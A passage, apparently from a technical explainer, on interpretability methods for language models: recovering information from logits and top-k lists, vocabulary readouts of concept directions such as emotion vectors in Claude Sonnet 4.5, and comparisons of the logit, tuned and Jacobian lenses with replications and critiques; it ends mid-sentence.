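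Multiplying a middle-layer state directly by W_U would show almost nothing of the dark component. By the final layer, that component had helped determine which answer the model favoured, and the top-k list would show the difference.

### Recovering details of a picture from the logits

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much of the state's other content gets into the list, using the yes-or-no questions about pictures described earlier. The pictures were 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, which varied in colour, shape, size and material, and a set of photographs. Three models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, answered the questions, and the team saved each model's hidden states and logits for the first token of the reply. They also saved trajectories, which are the logits that a tuned lens (a trained method for turning each layer's state into predictions) gave to the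 answer words across layers.

They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the scene from each record. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the colour of the object in question. With eight colours, guessing would be right about 12 percent of the time.

| What the probe had | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, from the best layer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
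| Trajectories of "yes", "no" and their variants | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Logits of all variants of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| About as many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Only the top 20 logits for each question | 0.37–0.48 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.30–0.36 |

With the logits of roughly 30 to 40 tokens, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B did almost as well as with a hidden state of thousands of numbers. The researchers used "top-k" to mean the tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data, and they recorded the logits of those same tokens for every question. Many of these tokens would rank far below 40th for a particular picture, so a per-position top-40 list would leave them out. The result therefore doesn't show that such a list contains nearly everything about the colour.

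The last row of the table is much closer to a real log. The researchers kept only each question's 20 highest logits and set all the others to the lowest visible value. Accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B dropped to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how many tokens the probe covered, which is well above chance but more than 0.35 below the accuracy from the hidden state. As in the toy example, much of the information was in the logits of tokens that didn't make the list. A log of log-probabilities could hold slightly less information than the raw logits, because it lacks the shift they all share.

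Colour is an imperfect test because many of the questions named it, so a probe could have recovered "blue" from the question alone, without the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues also checked properties that a question left out, such as the object's size when the question gave only its colour. Probes could recover these too, though less accurately than the properties in the question.

Details of the rest of the scene were much harder to recover from the lists. Always guessing the same number of background objects gave an average error of 2.00. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the error was 0.60 with the hidden state and 1.55 with the top 20 logits, even when the probe covered hundreds of tokens. The paper calls the hidden-state results close to the ceiling, which is generous for an error of 0.60, but the hidden state clearly contained much more about the background than the list did.

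The hidden-state figures come from the best-performing layer, usually a middle one, although the last layer typically performed about as well. The experiment covers only one position, just before a one-word answer. Words about the scene are unlikely next tokens there, so lists from the middle of a description might contain more information about the scene.

Probing a log this way requires labelled examples. In two of the tasks, probes restricted to the top 20 logits did better than chance with as few as 100 questions, and their accuracy began to level off at around 5,000.

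## Reading a concept direction as a list of tokens

The unembedding matrix W_U turns any vector of the model's hidden size into one score per token, so researchers can apply it to a concept direction as well as to a hidden state. The tokens whose logits the direction raises most and lowers most make up its vocabulary readout. Researchers often use this readout to judge whether a direction represents the concept they were looking for, because a list of tokens is much easier to check than a vector of, say, 4,096 numbers.

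### From a direction to a readout

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write the calculation as

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Applying the model's final normalisation to a concept direction v and multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives a vector w with one score per token. The researcher sorts the scores and looks at both ends of the list. The calculation omits the biases because adding a direction to a state doesn't change them. Dividing the direction by its own size doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies every score by the same number. The normalisation's learned scale can reorder the tokens, because it stretches some entries of the vector more than others.

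In the customer-support model, which has no normalisation, the direction for an annoyed customer was (0.6, 0.8). The row for lookup_order is (2.0, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0. The table gives all four scores and the logits at two states, both with a projection of 1.0 on "annoyed".

| Token | Readout of "annoyed" | Logit at (1.0, 0.5) | Logit at (−0.2, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
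| lookup_order | 2.0 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| ask_clarify | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| escalate_case | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| deny_request | −0.6 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The logits at any position split into a part from the direction and a part from everything else:

z = a · W_U v̂ + W_U (h − a v̂) + b

The first term is the readout multiplied by the projection a, so annoyance adds 2.0 to the logit of lookup_order at both states. The rest of the state adds 0.5 at (1.0, 0.5) but subtracts 1.0 at (−0.2, 1.4), where ask_clarify is the top prediction.

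A direction's readout depends only on the direction and the model's weights, so it is the same for every text. A top-k list is computed from the whole final state at one position in one text. A token can top the readout of a strongly active direction and still be missing from the list, because the rest of the state outweighs the direction's contribution.

The readout also treats the direction as if it were added directly to the final state. If the direction comes from layer 16, later layers can respond to it and change the logits in ways that multiplying by W_U leaves out.

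### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published readouts for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, which produced about 205,000 stories in all. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey fear, for example, through shaking hands or a racing heart.

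The team then ran the stories through the model and, at each layer, averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged these averages over all the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the mean across emotions to remove what the stories have in common.

The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded hidden states from neutral dialogues and found the directions in which those states varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half of the variance and removed the emotion vectors' components along them. This step reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in the projections but did not change the qualitative findings.

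The table shows four of the published readouts.

| Vector | Tokens raised most | Tokens lowered most |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | pleased, amusing, enjoying, anno, enjoyed |
| Afraid | panic, trem, terror, paran, Terror | enthusi, enthusiasm, anno, enjoyed, advent |
| Loving | treas, loved, ♥, treasure, loving | supposedly, presumably, passive, allegedly, fric |
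| Surprised | incred, shock, stun, stamm, 震 | dignity, apo, tonight, Tonight, glad |

The "desperate" vector raises "desperate" most, even though the prompt had banned the word from the stories. This suggests that the vector captured the concept and not just the wording of the stories. The tokens at the bottom of the lists are harder to interpret, since it isn't obvious why the vector for surprise should make "tonight" less likely.

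Readouts can also help a researcher decide which tokens to log. The top five for "afraid" don't include "afraid" or "fear", and several are only the beginnings of words, such as "trem" and "paran". A researcher who logged just the obvious words for fear would miss the tokens that the vector affects most.

A readout doesn't show which texts produce a high projection. The team checked this separately, using a large collection of other documents and prompts that differed in one detail. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the dose changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the projection on the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers. Projections measured just before a reply also predict the reply's emotional tone, and adding the vectors to the hidden state changes what the model writes.

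One emotion word can correspond to more than one direction. The team computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's, using dialogues in which the two felt different emotions. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, and the story vectors were closer to the speaker's set. A low projection on the story vector for "afraid" is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the other person's fear.

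### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well readouts describe directions in general. They studied what they call features, which here means single neurons and the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they compared short descriptions that a language model had written from three kinds of evidence:

- **Activating inputs:** the texts in which the feature was most active.
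- **Vocabulary readout:** the 50 tokens at each end of the readout.
- **Measured logit changes:** the 20 tokens at each end of a list of changes. To make it, they ran 32 random passages through the model, ran them again with the feature held at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit.

The readout needs only one matrix multiplication. The measured changes require running the model, but they include the effects of any later layers.

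The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

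The samples contained 4,160 features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B, 2,880 from GPT-2 small and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Each column of the table gives the percentage of descriptions in one of these groups that passed each test. The columns come from different models, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

| Description made from | Input test, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct neurons | Output test, Gemma-2 2B residual-stream features |
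|---|---|---|
| Activating inputs | 85.6 | 49.2 |
| Vocabulary readout | 71.2 | 56.5 |
| Measured logit changes | 74.0 | 54.9 |

Descriptions written from activating inputs better predicted what triggers a feature, while those written from outputs better predicted what the feature does. This pattern held in every model and feature type, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. A method that writes several descriptions from activating inputs and keeps the best scored 89.8 on the input test. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. On Gemma-2, they scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method.

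The input test is lenient, because any difference in the right direction counts as a pass. The output test is noisy, as the paper acknowledges. The readout scored 56.5 percent on it, so the judge picked the wrong texts for more than two features in five. The scores for the readout and the measured changes were too close to rank, since each has a margin of about two points. Readouts did better on the output test in later layers, as one would expect if the layers after a direction transform it before it reaches W_U.

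The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the activating texts and the readout suggested much the same concept. In 23, the readout suggested a broader concept than the texts did, and in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active in passages about business competition, while its output side promoted the idea of war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation.

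Readouts can suggest inputs for features that seem never to activate. The team sampled 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 and built up to 1,600 prompts for each, using either the tokens in the output-based lists or descriptions based on them. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9.1 percent of those from the feed-forward blocks. For 73 percent of the features activated this way, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. With so many attempts per feature, some of these activations may have little to do with the readout.

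### Tokens the model has read and tokens it will write

A clear readout can describe the word the model has just processed rather than the word it is about to write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used two scores to distinguish these cases for features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that appear among its readout's top 20 tokens. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how probable the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens became.

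They sampled 100 features from every layer. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

Two of their features show the difference. A feature at layer 8 has a readout made up entirely of variants of "primary" and is mostly active on that word. Amplifying it moderately didn't produce the word, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has a readout of variants of "hair" and an input score of zero. Amplifying it by the right amount led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

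In a log, the "primary" feature would be active on the word "primary", and the top-k list from the same position would probably contain "school". The feature contributes to that prediction, but its readout shows the word the model has read. A mismatch between a direction's readout and the top-k list is therefore poor evidence that the direction is irrelevant to the prediction, particularly in the early layers. The output score has the same weakness because it counts only the tokens in the readout. The "primary" feature scored about 0.000005 even though it could change the text drastically.

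### Directions that pass one check and fail another

Some directions separate examples well but have meaningless token readouts. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) studied which steps in a model's mathematical reasoning matter, where a step is roughly a sentence. It counted a step as important if the model could not reach the right answer without it. Linear probes that used the hidden states of all layers distinguished important steps from removable ones 75 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

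They then multiplied each layer's probe weights by the unembedding matrix. At one layer the highest-scoring tokens included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon", and at another they were mostly three-digit numbers. The readouts made no sense at any layer in any of the five models, on either set of problems.

The probes were accurate on steps they hadn't trained on, so these readouts don't show that the probes failed. There may be no token that means "this step can't be left out". Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any feature that words don't naturally express, such as a token's position in the text. The probes also combined all the layers, so the weights for one layer might make sense only together with the others.

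Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion throughout a text, even while the character wasn't expressing it. They generated dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked or wrote about something else. They then trained a classifier on the hidden states to identify the emotion from 15 options, for which chance accuracy is 6.7 percent. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71 percent when characters expressed the emotion naturally, 76 percent when they hid it, and 39 percent when they discussed a neutral topic.

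On ordinary documents, however, the passages with the highest projections had little discernible emotional content, and even those projections were very low. The team suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues would have had the same quirks, so a high score on them couldn't reveal the problem. Running the direction over unrelated text takes little compute and would have caught the problem early.

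### Measuring a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that, at the final layer, measuring a concept by projection and changing the output by adding a direction generally require different directions.

The measuring direction comes from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the W_U row for "queen" minus the row for "king" points the same way as the row for "woman" minus the row for "man", then projecting a state onto that direction measures how strongly the model favours the female word in any such pair.

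Changing the output is harder, because a change in gender shouldn't also change the language. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. The table shows a made-up model with two-dimensional states. "Roi" and "reine" are French for "king" and "queen".

| Token | Row of W_U | Readout of (1, 0) | Readout of (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
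| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| reine | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

The rows for "queen" and "king" differ by (1, 0), and so do those for "reine" and "roi", so (1, 0) measures gender exactly. Adding it to a state makes "queen" e (about 2.7) times as likely relative to "king", as intended. But it also makes "roi" 1.8 times as likely relative to "king", which pushes the model towards French. Adding (1, −0.75) instead has the same effect on gender and no effect on language.

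The causal inner product leads from one direction to the other. It replaces the ordinary inner product u · v with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U across the vocabulary. In the example, the inverse of this matrix has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (4, −3), which points the same way as (1, −0.75). The directions for gender and language have an ordinary inner product of 0.6 and a causal inner product of zero.

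This works if the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for example, shouldn't reveal much about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues also point out that training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, since two models can make identical predictions with different angles between their concepts.

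The usual method subtracts the average hidden state of one set of texts from that of another. If the sets differ only in the concept, this gives the kind of direction that changes the output, which would be (1, −0.75) in the example. Moving a state by (0, 1) makes the model favour French without changing the odds of "queen" against "king", but it lowers the state's projection onto (1, −0.75), scaled to length one, by 0.6. A drop in the logged gender projection therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the relative probabilities of "king" and "queen" have changed.

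A readout shows how adding a direction would change the output, so it is better suited to directions meant to change the output than to probe weights. This may partly explain the meaningless readouts for reasoning steps, although the example suggests that the lists would be contaminated by other concepts, not random.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For all but one of them, the word pairs shared a common direction. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction didn't. They also used the directions to change the model's output. After the prompt "Long live the", the most probable next token was "king". Adding the computed gender direction made "queen" the most probable, and at the greatest strength the top five tokens were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman"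 and "women".

The study also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal when the vectors have thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't occur under the theory. This criticism doesn't affect the algebra for the final layer or the tests with "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues left the middle layers, where most concept directions come from, to future work.

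## Reading middle layers as ranked lists of tokens

A lens tries to account for the later layers, which multiplying a middle-layer vector by W_U leaves out. It turns the hidden state at one layer and position into a ranked list of tokens, in the same form as the model's own top-k list. The three best-known lenses share one formula:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and the matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ replace all layers after layer ℓ. The lenses differ only in how researchers choose A_ℓ and b_ℓ.

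### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses h_ℓ unchanged, so A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero. The final state equals h_ℓ plus the sum of the later layers' outputs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets that sum to zero.

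The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents concepts in the same directions as the final layer. In the customer-support example, suppose the later layers rotate the state by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). A middle-layer state of (−0.5, 1.0) then becomes the final state (1.0, 0.5), and the model's most probable token is lookup_order, at 0.637. The logit lens multiplies (−0.5, 1.0) by W_U without the rotation, so it ranks ask_clarify first, at 0.361, and lookup_order last, at 0.170.

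Real models also change their directions between layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the further apart two layers were, the less alike the patterns of variation in their hidden states. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where its lists approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer, but it does poorly on several other model families. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

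The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the final layer's average. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. A token near the top of a logit-lens list may appear there for most texts, so it's worth checking the lens's output on unrelated text before interpreting the token.

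### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own method, the tuned lens, learns A_ℓ and b_ℓ separately for each layer. Training starts from the identity matrix and adjusts both to minimise the divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Training the tuned lens needs no labelled examples, because the target is the model's own final prediction. A logged top-k list contains the largest entries of that target. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens matched the final predictions more closely than the logit lens did, and it was much less biased towards particular tokens.

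The tuned lens is good for finding out how early a prediction takes shape, but poor for finding concepts that the model uses on the way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after first working out "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 whatever the model's actual depth. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

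In roughly the first third of the layers, the fitted matrix was close to the identity. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the learned bias b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so its token lists for these layers are mostly a guess about text in general.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later. They measured how the final states would change if the middle-layer state changed slightly. The rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final state changes as number j of the middle-layer state increases. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so they used an average:

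J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the middle-layer state and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average is over t, t′ and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The Jacobian lens sets A_ℓ to J_ℓ and b_ℓ to zero.

For each prompt, the software runs the model forwards once, then backwards once for every number in the final state, or 4,096 times for a state of 4,096 numbers. Researchers need to do this only once per model. Ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at finding unspoken words. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added irrelevant tokens.

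The difference between fitting a map and averaging Jacobians is easiest to see in a made-up model with two tokens and no normalisation. The row of W_U is (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". The middle-layer state is (1, 0) in texts about spiders and (0, 0) in all others. The later layers add 4 to the second number whenever the first is above 0.5, so the final states are (1, 4) and (0, 0). For a text about spiders, the lists are:

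| List | Vector multiplied by W_U | Top token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | (1, 4) | eight | 0.953 |
| Tuned lens | (1, 4) | eight | 0.953 |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 0) | spider | 0.731 |

The tuned lens can match the model exactly, because a state of (1, 0) always leads to "eight". The Jacobian is the identity matrix here because raising the first number from 1 to 1.01 doesn't cross the threshold, so the second number stays the same.

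Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that the two approaches can also coincide. If hidden states have a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit by least squares:

E[J] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f turns the middle-layer state into the average of the present and later final states. The made-up model's two maps differ because its states take only two values, which is very far from Gaussian. The tuned lens is also trained only on the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. Both differences could explain why the tuned lens skips ahead.

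Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Projecting a state onto the row for "spider" gives that token's Jacobian-lens score, up to a scale factor that all tokens share. Researchers can therefore log scores for chosen tokens without storing whole states. They can also use W_U J_ℓ instead of W_U to read a middle-layer concept direction as tokens, which adds an estimate of how the later layers transform it.

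The vocabulary has far more tokens than a state has numbers, so some combination of these directions can produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the vectors that a few of the directions, usually up to 25, can produce with no negative weights. This makes the J-space a collection of cones, not a single subspace. In the layers where the lens gives meaningful lists, J-space combinations explained at most 10 percent more of the variance in the hidden states than the same number of random directions did. A Jacobian-lens list therefore describes only a small part of a state.

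### What the recorded list adds

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that J_ℓ is the identity matrix at the last layer, so the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both give the model's own predictions there. In a grid with one ranked list per layer, the recorded top-k list is the last row, and researchers can compare every other row with it.

The alignment check described earlier, which compares the final-layer lens list with the logged list, also tests the lens software. *JLence*, an open-source reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, passed this test on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, with identical logits from both sources. The test included Gemma 2's soft cap.

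The comparison can also distinguish concepts the model hasn't stated from the tokens it predicts next. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B after the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, its list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens gave continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers shown. It listed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

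"Spiders" would be an odd next word after "has". If the Jacobian lens lists it at that position but the top-k predictions don't, the lens is probably showing a step on the way to the answer. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to study how models recognise danger, also warns against reading a Jacobian-lens list as a prediction of the next token.

A word missing from the top-k list at position t could be one the model writes ten tokens later, since J_ℓ includes effects on later positions. The lens list at t should therefore be compared with the top-k lists from t onwards, and with the tokens that actually followed.

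When a chosen word falls outside a short lens list, it helps to store its exact rank. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that a very high percentile can hide a rank in the thousands. Its example is a token above the 99.5th percentile that ranked 1,155th in a vocabulary of 248,320.

Storing a 20-token lens list for every layer of a 32-layer model takes 5,120 bytes per position, or about 5 GB for a million positions, which is about 2 percent of the space the hidden states need.

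### The "count to five" example

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate the lens with the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five in its reply. In the grid of Jacobian-lens lists, tokens for counting were prominent, and "halfway" and "done" tracked the model's progress, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. Tokens such as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, these tokens gave way to the token the model was about to write.

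The introspection tokens are weak evidence about how the model regards itself, because it was prompted to introspect. But they show that a middle layer can represent an instruction while the top-k list contains only the next number. The lens gave similar results when the researchers told the model to concentrate on a subject while copying an unrelated sentence.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists were noise. Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. The workspace band runs from about layer 38 to layer 92 on their scale. Several measurements place the boundaries at similar depths:

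- **Match with the next token:** the model's most probable next token was almost never among the lens's top tokens in the early layers. It appeared slowly more often through the middle and much more often in the last few layers.
- **Sharpness:** the lens scores didn't favour any particular tokens much until about a third of the way through.
- **Persistence:** in the middle layers, the top token tended to stay the same over neighbouring positions. In the early and last layers, it changed almost as often as chance would predict.

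The first measurement uses the top-k list as its reference, so a researcher who has logged these lists can find where another model switches to next-token prediction. The table shows how the three lenses behave in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layer ranges are approximate and have small gaps between them because the team sampled only 25 layers.

| Layers (0–100) | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
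|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Noise | Noise | A general guess that mostly ignores the text |
| 38–58 | Begins to list unspoken concepts | Mostly noise | Predicted output |
| 62–92 | Unspoken concepts | Begins to list the same concepts | Predicted output |
| Last few | Next token | Next token | Next token |

*Gathered, Not Admitted* reports a narrower range of layers in another model. When the task required the model to name a concept or reason with it, the concept reached the top of the list at layers 42 to 45. When the passage was the same but the task was different, those layers listed words related to the other task, or blanks. Above layer 48, every list reverted to formatting tokens. Someone reading only a late layer would have missed the concept, even though the lens matches the model's output most closely there.

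### Are the early layers really empty?

Noisy lists in the early layers could mean that those layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read the concepts they contain. Findings by Yan and colleagues support the second explanation. The Jacobian lens replaces a nonlinear computation with a matrix, and it uses an average Jacobian instead of the best linear fit. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both approximations were larger the further a layer was from the output. So the lists might be noisy in early layers whatever those layers contain.

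An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the lens, gives some support to the first explanation. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly as they adjusted the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The boundary near layer 38 therefore seems to be a real feature of the model. The earlier layers might still hold something the model could report, and the team leaves that question open.

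### How well the lenses find unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's prediction. A lens succeeded if the word was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the score combined the results for many values of k.

The Jacobian lens had the best score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-fact questions and word associations, but substantial for arithmetic, planning a rhyme, correcting typing errors, and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Every intermediate word was a single token, so the test left out the concepts that are hardest for these lenses. In swap experiments, the Jacobian lens's directions also had larger effects on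 the answers than those of the other two.

The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they designed the lens to find words other than the next token. Agreement with the top-k list in the middle layers therefore doesn't measure the lens's quality.

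### Checks and objections

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is a public review that Anthropic requested. The reviewer reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and was convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens does. But the review describes the Jacobian lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and produce many false positives. The reviewer recommends using it to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and is more doubtful about using it to confirm them.

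The review also argues that most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions, since versions limited to the current position did only slightly better. A model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may recall "basketball" at that point, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that includes later positions can detect the word because the model might say it eventually.

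*JLence* reproduced five of six headline findings on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a single Mac. One test asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens ranked "Paris" in the thousands or worse until layer 31. "Paris" was also the next token, so its early appearance shows only that the answer was visible through the Jacobian lens at an earlier layer. "France" is better evidence that the lens can show intermediate steps, because the model used it without writing it.

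The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depended on model size. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens's top token matched the model's prediction at least as often as the Jacobian lens's did. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens's top token matched 10.7 percent of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues had reported that removing active J-space directions nearly eliminated Claude's ability to answer multi-step questions but left most ordinary text prediction intact. *JLence* did not reproduce this selectivity. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, removing 40 J-space directions lowered reasoning scores by 35.6 percent, but removing random directions lowered them by 31.8 percent. *JLence* chose the directions by a simpler method than Anthropic's, so the failure could come from the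 method as well as from the smaller model.

Another independent test, on GPT-2, favoured the logit lens. The Jacobian lens gave the model's own next token a worse rank at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version, and at 22 of 23 layers in the 355-million-parameter version. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly. The Jacobian lens also did worse on words one to five positions further ahead, which is a more serious failure because it ought to predict those better. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Neither measurement tested for intermediate words that the model doesn't output, and the logit lens does unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result is a good reason to test the Jacobian lens on any small model before relying on it.

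Yan and colleagues raise a different problem. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence of middle-layer states on final states, and the average in J_ℓ hides this. Many of these pairs have t′ close to t, so they mainly concern the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that affect many later positions or are affected by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects made it considerably better at finding intermediate concepts.

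Including or excluding pairs with t′ close to t did not separate the near-term predictions from the longer-lasting concepts, because the lens became better or worse at finding both together. A Jacobian-lens list therefore contains both kinds of word. Comparing it with the recorded top-k lists is a simple way to identify the near-term predictions.

The R-lens, another proposed improvement, replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing how much each part of a network contributed to its output. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the R-lens produces fewer irrelevant tokens and finds some intermediate concepts in earlier layers.

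### Concepts longer than one token

All these lenses rank single tokens, because W_U has one row per token. A state that represents "black hole" can at best rank "black" near the top, and so can a state that represents "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses this with a two-stage method called Concept Lens.

The first stage proposes candidates by taking tokens from a Jacobian-lens list, including some from lower ranks, as possible first words and asking the model to complete each one given the original prompt. For example, "Black" might become "black hole".

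The second stage scores each candidate against the hidden state. It places the candidate in a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The hidden states at selected positions in the unrelated sentence, minus their usual values there, give a direction v_C for the concept. In the notation above, the score is

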